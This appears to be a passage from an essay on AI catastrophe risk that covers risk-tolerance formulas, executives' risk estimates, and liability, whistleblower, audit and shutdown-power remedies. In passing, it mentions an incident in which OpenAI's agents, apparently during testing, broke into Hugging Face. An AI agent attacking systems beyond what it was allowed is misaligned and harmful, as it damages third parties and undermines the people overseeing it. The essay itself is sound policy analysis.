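Death counts as zero. An average American gets 6 from a year of life. Somebody who consumes ten times as much gets 6.9, and even unlimited consumption would bring only 7. A person should take a gamble if its success, multiplied by the chance of surviving it, is worth more than his present life. The highest risk he should accept is therefore 1 minus the value of his present life divided by the value of success:

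| Present consumption | Success doubles it | Success makes it unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the average | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| The average | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Ten times the average | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(The calculation ignores the ordinary growth that people would enjoy without AI, which would lower all the figures.)

In this model, no amount of money would persuade someone with ten times the average consumption to accept a 2% chance of death. An employee with average consumption whose shares would raise it tenfold should accept up to a 13% chance. This suggests that an AI executive who is already a billionaire is less likely to be gambling for money than junior staff whose shares would transform their lives, some of whom also run the safety tests.

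The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Under another common assumption, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same value, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, as most people probably would.

Executives may also want things other than money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the "disproportionate profits and glory" that might go to people who take part in a successful launch of superintelligence. A billionaire can't do much with another billion, but being rich may not lessen the desire to be remembered as the person who built the first superintelligence. Nobody has measured how much risk AI executives would accept for that recognition.

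### Years left to live

Success could also give people more years of life. Suppose a self-interested person expects to live *R* more years without advanced AI and would gain another *N* years if it succeeded. If it failed, with probability *p*, he would die at once. Going ahead increases the number of years he can expect if

(1 − *p*)(*R* + *N*) > *R*

which means that

*p* < *N* / (*R* + *N*)

This is the break-even formula again, with gain and loss measured in years. Bostrom uses the same reasoning in his paper's simplest model. He assumes that success would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The table compares his figure with a gain of only 20 years.

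| Years left without AI | Highest risk for 20 more years | Highest risk for 1,400 years in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.3% |

Two people who would die in a catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether to risk one. A 50% chance of extinction is a good bet for a selfish person with ten years left but a terrible one for his granddaughter. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

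Age separates executives from the public less than these figures might suggest. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, so they can expect to live roughly 40 more years, which is also Bostrom's rounded figure for the average person alive today. The sharpest conflict is among members of the public. Executives are also rich and presumably healthy, so by Bostrom's account they should want to wait longer than many of the people they are putting at risk.

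Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. The comparison is fair for someone close to death but weaker for a healthy child. It also leaves out consent, since a surgeon operates only on the patient who has agreed, whereas AI could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

The simple model behind the 97% figure favors a launch even when the risk is very high. At a risk of 96%, a launch would kill about 7.7 billion people on average, yet life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 because survivors in the calculation live for so long. Few people would call that a good bargain, and Bostrom points out that few would even take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, although the formula rates accepting and declining the flip as equally good.

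He therefore adds several refinements. People should be more cautious when each extra year is worth a little less than the last. When safety research is making AI less dangerous, they should often wait, though usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. In many of his examples, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers learn most once they have the system to study.

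Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. A reply in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Counting future generations would favour more caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive who thinks only of his own life may therefore take too much risk on everyone else's behalf, even though he would die with them.

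People don't decide by this formula alone, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and might have 25 years left, so by the formula he should accept a risk of death of up to 44% to gain another 20 years. Many old people care more about their grandchildren than about living longer, and the votes on conscription suggest that a threat to a child can change a parent's decision. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

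In Jones's fuller model, the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on whether AI lengthens life. The model compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 10% under AI. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, as in the table of incomes, a society should accept an extinction risk of only about 5% for the faster growth, and about 7% for unlimited wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model, in which the danger grows as AI makes society richer. It also finds that society should tolerate very little extinction risk when extra consumption loses value quickly, however much AI speeds up growth.

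### What the leaders say about the risk

Stockton Rush probably thought Titan was safe, but AI leaders have talked about the danger of their own technology for years. Häggström notes that Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% that year. Both signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three men's companies have since built much more capable models.

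Amodei's range is above the 5% risk that Jones's model allows for economic growth alone, and below the 33% that a selfish person with 40 years left to live might accept in exchange for 20 more. So going ahead could make sense for Amodei if he expects AI to lengthen lives, but would be much harder to justify if he expects it only to make people richer. He has not said that he reasons this way. His figure was about advanced AI in general, so it wasn't an estimate of the danger added by any one Anthropic model, and he may have changed his mind since.

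Häggström suggests that the leaders continue partly because they are confident their own staff can solve the safety problem in time, and partly because they believe humanity will be better off if their company builds superintelligence first. He writes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Altman himself warned the Security Council that a company which thinks only it can be trusted can use that belief to justify almost anything.

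Commercial incentives matter too. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", as Rogelberg reports. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company that month, wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Decision-makers may also go ahead because they expect their rivals to do so. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" by the companies.

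The leaders sounded cautious at the UN in September 2026. Amodei said that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new model safe. That promise is broader than the company's written policy, which commits it to delay in only two situations. Altman said that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits are great. Neither seems to have told the council what probability of catastrophe would be too high.

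*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the British and US governments drew opposite conclusions from the session. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were telling the world that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or create a new global body to constrain it.

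This is a problem for the view that deciders should share the danger. The people running these companies say that their technology could kill everyone, themselves included, and they keep building it. Supporters of the view can point to OpenAI's pause in August as evidence that fear has some effect, but fear of lawsuits would have had the same effect. They can also say that the leaders would have been even more reckless if they had been safe. This may be true, but nobody can test it, because human extinction would kill every AI executive, so there is no safe group to compare them with.

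The people who run AI companies may also be unusually willing to take the risk. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 25% and found that unbearable would probably not have founded an AI company, or would have left. If the people most frightened by the danger work elsewhere, the fact that AI executives face it too can't make the industry careful.

### The sceptics' reading

Some critics don't believe the executives expect a catastrophe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of extinction protects AI companies from regulation. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making.

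He compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Warnings about the end of civilisation made these problems look small and suggested that only the companies understood the technology well enough to control it.

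Kayser-Bril's best evidence is what the executives did. In March 2023 several of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them kept to it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. By his account, she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

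This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that the executives invented them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely, and that the executives more probably noticed how well the story worked. In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Altman was already listing an attack by AI among the most likely ways for the world to end, and he had much less to gain then from distracting regulators. A broken promise to stop isn't strong evidence of insincerity either, because a person can believe in a 10% risk and still think it worth taking, as the age calculation shows.

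The sceptics also disagree about what the warnings are meant to achieve. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening politicians so that they would regulate open-source models out of existence. Kayser-Bril thinks the purpose is to avoid regulation. Both could be right if a company wants strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself. But Amodei asked the UN for common testing standards, which would bind his own company too.

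If the sceptics are right, the argument from equal exposure fails completely, because a danger that executives don't believe in can't make them careful. The sceptics' point about ordinary harms doesn't depend on whether executives are sincere. Someone who loses a job to a biased hiring program, or finds her face in a deepfake, is harmed whether or not AI could end the world, and the executive whose company made the model is unlikely to suffer the same harm.

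## Ways to move the cost to the deciders or the decision to the exposed

When some people decide on a risk and others are exposed to it, one kind of remedy makes the decision-makers lose something if they harm other people. Another kind gives workers, outside experts or governments some of the knowledge and power that executives now hold. For frontier AI, most of these remedies are still proposals or voluntary promises.

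### Making developers pay for a catastrophe

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for American states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the developer was careless. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot do this when the company controls the evidence.

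The bill would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage in a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own, and they could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Victims of smaller disasters would still have to rely on existing law.

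Most of the cost would fall on the company and its shareholders. The bill also defines as a developer anyone who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over its models, so a chief executive might be personally liable. It excludes passive investors and board members without that authority, so the directors who can reverse a release at OpenAI would probably not be liable.

The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). But in the United States, a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

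### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and nobody could sue a company that had caused human extinction. Damage of $10 trillion is possible. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

This limit also affects the decision to deploy. Suppose a release would earn the company $50 billion and benefit nobody else. If the company had to pay for all $10 trillion of damage, it would break even at a risk of about 0.5%. Because it can lose only $1 trillion, it would go ahead at any risk up to 4.8%. In the invented launch, society and the manager on the ground had these same two thresholds.

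Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict liability handles this problem worse than negligence does. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and three levels of safety work. The first three columns of the table give his figures. The last two add the cost of the safety work to the average loss from a catastrophe, with the developer's loss capped at its $5 billion of assets.

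| Safety work | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's average total | Society's average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose basic safety work, although comprehensive work is by far the best for society. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept advanced work as reasonable, the developer would do it, because spending $50 million is better than an average total of $60 million.

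Negligence liability would also give the developer some incentive to do the comprehensive work. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive would be significant, but in this example it would be too small. Even if the court demanded comprehensive work, the developer would do better on average to stay with basic work and risk bankruptcy.

Another advantage of negligence cases is that victims have to find out what the company knew. The estate of a teenager who killed himself has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Developers also can't defend themselves just by showing that their rivals are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which the court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though many tugs had none.

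But Ramakrishnan warns that under either rule, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious problem for the view that deciders should share the danger. A manager about to board a shuttle wants to know whether the seals are sound, but a company that expects to be sued may prefer to have no record that it knew they were faulty. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace pre-release regulation.

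Friedman suggests making rivals pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If five companies were worth $1 trillion each, together they could pay half of a $10 trillion loss. They would also have a reason to watch one another, as American utilities did after Three Mile Island. But the nuclear industry's common fund has a ceiling, and Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the damage.

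### Charging for near misses

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil summarises his proposal to make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would award punitive damages, a sum added to a victim's compensation to punish and deter, when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one.

Suppose a release carries a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, or $10 billion on average. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected payment would be only $1 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million. If a court would add $90 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected payment would rise by the missing $9 billion.

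That award would be 900 times the victims' losses. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing an award on harm that might have happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards well above nine times the victims' compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal.

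The proposal works only if small accidents are more common than large ones. If the smaller accident also had a 0.1% chance, the award would have to be $9 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil accepts this limit in a post for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, so he would base the award on how much preventing the small accidents would help to prevent a catastrophe.

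The Hugging Face break-in might be the kind of near miss he has in mind, because OpenAI's agents did limited harm with abilities that could cause much more.

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or deploy a model only if it found an insurer willing to cover it at a price it could afford. Insurers could then in effect veto a model and would have a reason to demand evidence, which would help if the executives were overconfident. But insurers can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster either. And if they charged careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance would create moral hazard of its own. The Future of Life Institute's model bill doesn't require insurance.

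### Personal duties for senior managers

A company can pay a fine without its managers losing anything. British banking rules therefore make senior managers personally accountable. Since 2016, each has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

A similar rule for AI could apply to chief executives and to officers such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A regulator could set a fine that one person could pay, unlike the overturned award against TEPCO's former executives. It could also act on a skipped test or a misleading report, years before anyone was harmed. The New England bankers were more careful when their own households' money was at stake, which gives some reason to expect that this would work.

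But a personal duty needs clear rules that establish when a manager has broken it, and AI developers still write most of their own rules. Managers might also protect themselves by collecting signatures and legal opinions instead of learning more about the danger.

### Workers who can stop the work

American safety rules protect workers who refuse a task because they reasonably believe it could kill them and there is no time to call an inspector. An agreement between the United Mine Workers of America and the coal companies gave miners broader powers. Their safety committees could inspect a mine, accompany federal inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down a dangerous section.

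In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for differences between the mines, she found 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths at the union mines.

Union mines reported more injuries in total, probably because their miners were more willing to report minor ones. Morantz therefore relies on deaths and traumatic injuries, which are harder to hide. Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit from unions, and some found more injuries at union mines. She suggests that poor records and frequent strikes may explain the difference, and that the union may have improved its safety work since then.

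This is the best measured evidence for giving exposed people some authority, but unions weren't assigned to mines at random, so union mines may have been safer for reasons the study didn't adjust for. Unions also train miners and press companies to fix hazards, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the power to close a section.

The miners' committees fit all three views unusually well because their members shared the danger, knew the mine and had authority to act. Testers at an AI developer could have similar authority over a release, and they would know more about the model than almost anyone. But many of the testers would own shares in the company, and they would all be acting for billions of people who hadn't chosen them.

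### Protecting staff who speak up

Whistleblower laws leave the decision with executives but make it safer for employees to tell outsiders about a danger. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how this gap affected Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company.

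They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet because they can't tell either.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report a catastrophic danger even if their employer has broken no law. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A programmer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify.

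The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and all current and former employees of AI companies. It would treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as a violation that staff could report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

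A law like this fits the view that knowledge matters most, and it could help the exposed use whatever authority they already have. It works best when there is time to act. Roger Boisjoly had one night to get a warning past his managers, and protection against dismissal wouldn't have helped him work out whom to call.

### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

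Such evaluators could see a dangerous model before its release, without waiting for the company to publish its own analysis. But both promises are voluntary. Access alone also wouldn't let an evaluator delay a release, whereas the nuclear utilities' inspectors could at least threaten a plant's insurance.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it was a plan for the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still matter in a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can use voluntary standards to decide what reasonable care requires. If they are right, a developer that had promised an audit and skipped it would be in a weaker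 position.

Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, but it is too new to have much of a record. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by independent organisations. The act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

An audit gives an outsider knowledge, but the outsider may still depend on the company. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them, just as Thiokol had a reason to please NASA. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a government official license the reviewers, though they may still want to be hired again.

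### Who can block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan for a permanent ban on building superintelligence, which would take the decision away from companies.

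The word "imminent" could put government officials in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who couldn't prove that the seals would fail. Senators have discussed a different rule, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. This would put the burden of proof on the company. The senators also discussed involving federal courts whenever the government wanted to block a release.

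None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress. But Trump had said in September that existing powers were enough, and if he vetoed the bill, the Democrats could not override him on their own, because they would have 56 of 100 senators and would need two-thirds.

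The European Commission already has such a power under the EU's AI Act. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine one that refuses. It has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The power applies to models on the European market, so it probably offers little protection against an American company's own tests, such as the one from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

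| Remedy | Who gains what | Binding on AI developers? | Used? | View it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Victims can claim without proving fault | No, a model bill | Not for AI catastrophes | Shared danger, in money |
| Damages for near misses | Courts can charge for a risk | No, a proposal | No | Shared danger, in money |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers can refuse cover | No, a proposal | For nuclear plants | Shared danger and knowledge |
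| Senior-manager duties | Regulators can punish individuals | No | In British banking | Shared danger, in money and career |
| Stop-work powers | Workers can halt dangerous work | Not for releases | In coal mines | All three |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can warn outsiders | Yes, in California | Little public record | Knowledge |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can see unreleased models | No, a promise | Pledged in September 2026 | Knowledge |
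| Illinois audit law | Auditors can examine developers | Yes | Too new to judge | Knowledge |
| White House accord | Auditors and board committees gain oversight | No | Signed in September 2026 | Knowledge |
| European Commission's powers | Officials can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, in the EU | Too new to judge | A say for the exposed |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary can suspend development | No, a bill | No | A say for the exposed |

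A public power to block releases satisfies the third view only through representatives, who may decide not to use it, just as the regulator at Davis-Besse chose not to use its own power. The American commerce secretary would also represent only Americans.

### Whether the exposed can judge technical risks

The usual objection to giving exposed people a say is that they judge technical risks badly. Most people who live near a reactor can't check its safety analysis, and very few could interpret a frontier model's test results. They may fear a spectacular but unlikely accident more than a common one, or feel safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

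This is a good argument against holding a referendum on each release. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to executives, who also misjudge risks. Stockton Rush understood submersibles far better than his passengers did, but he still died with them in one.

Exposed people can also appoint experts who answer to them. A miner doesn't have to understand ventilation or roof supports if somebody on his side does. The *In These Times* article *When Unions Save Lives* quotes Tony Oppegard, a mine-safety lawyer, as saying that the union appoints safety committeemen "to look out for the safety of their fellow workers". Miners can tell whether the committeeman turns up, listens to them and acts on their complaints, even if they can't check his engineering.

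The miners had three advantages that the public lacks: they worked in one place, belonged to an organisation that could pay for expertise, and could see some of the danger for themselves. Even so, the arrangement was fragile. About 20% of mines had a union in 1993, and fewer than 10% did by 2010. The people exposed to advanced AI are spread across every country, and most of them have no organisation that could choose an evaluator or dismiss a bad one.

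Legislatures are the nearest substitute for a direct decision by the people exposed. They could appoint evaluators, pay them from public funds and let them delay a release for a few weeks while they examined the evidence. Keeping the delay short would limit the harm from a false alarm. The evaluators could estimate the danger, but the legislature would still have to tell them how much to accept.
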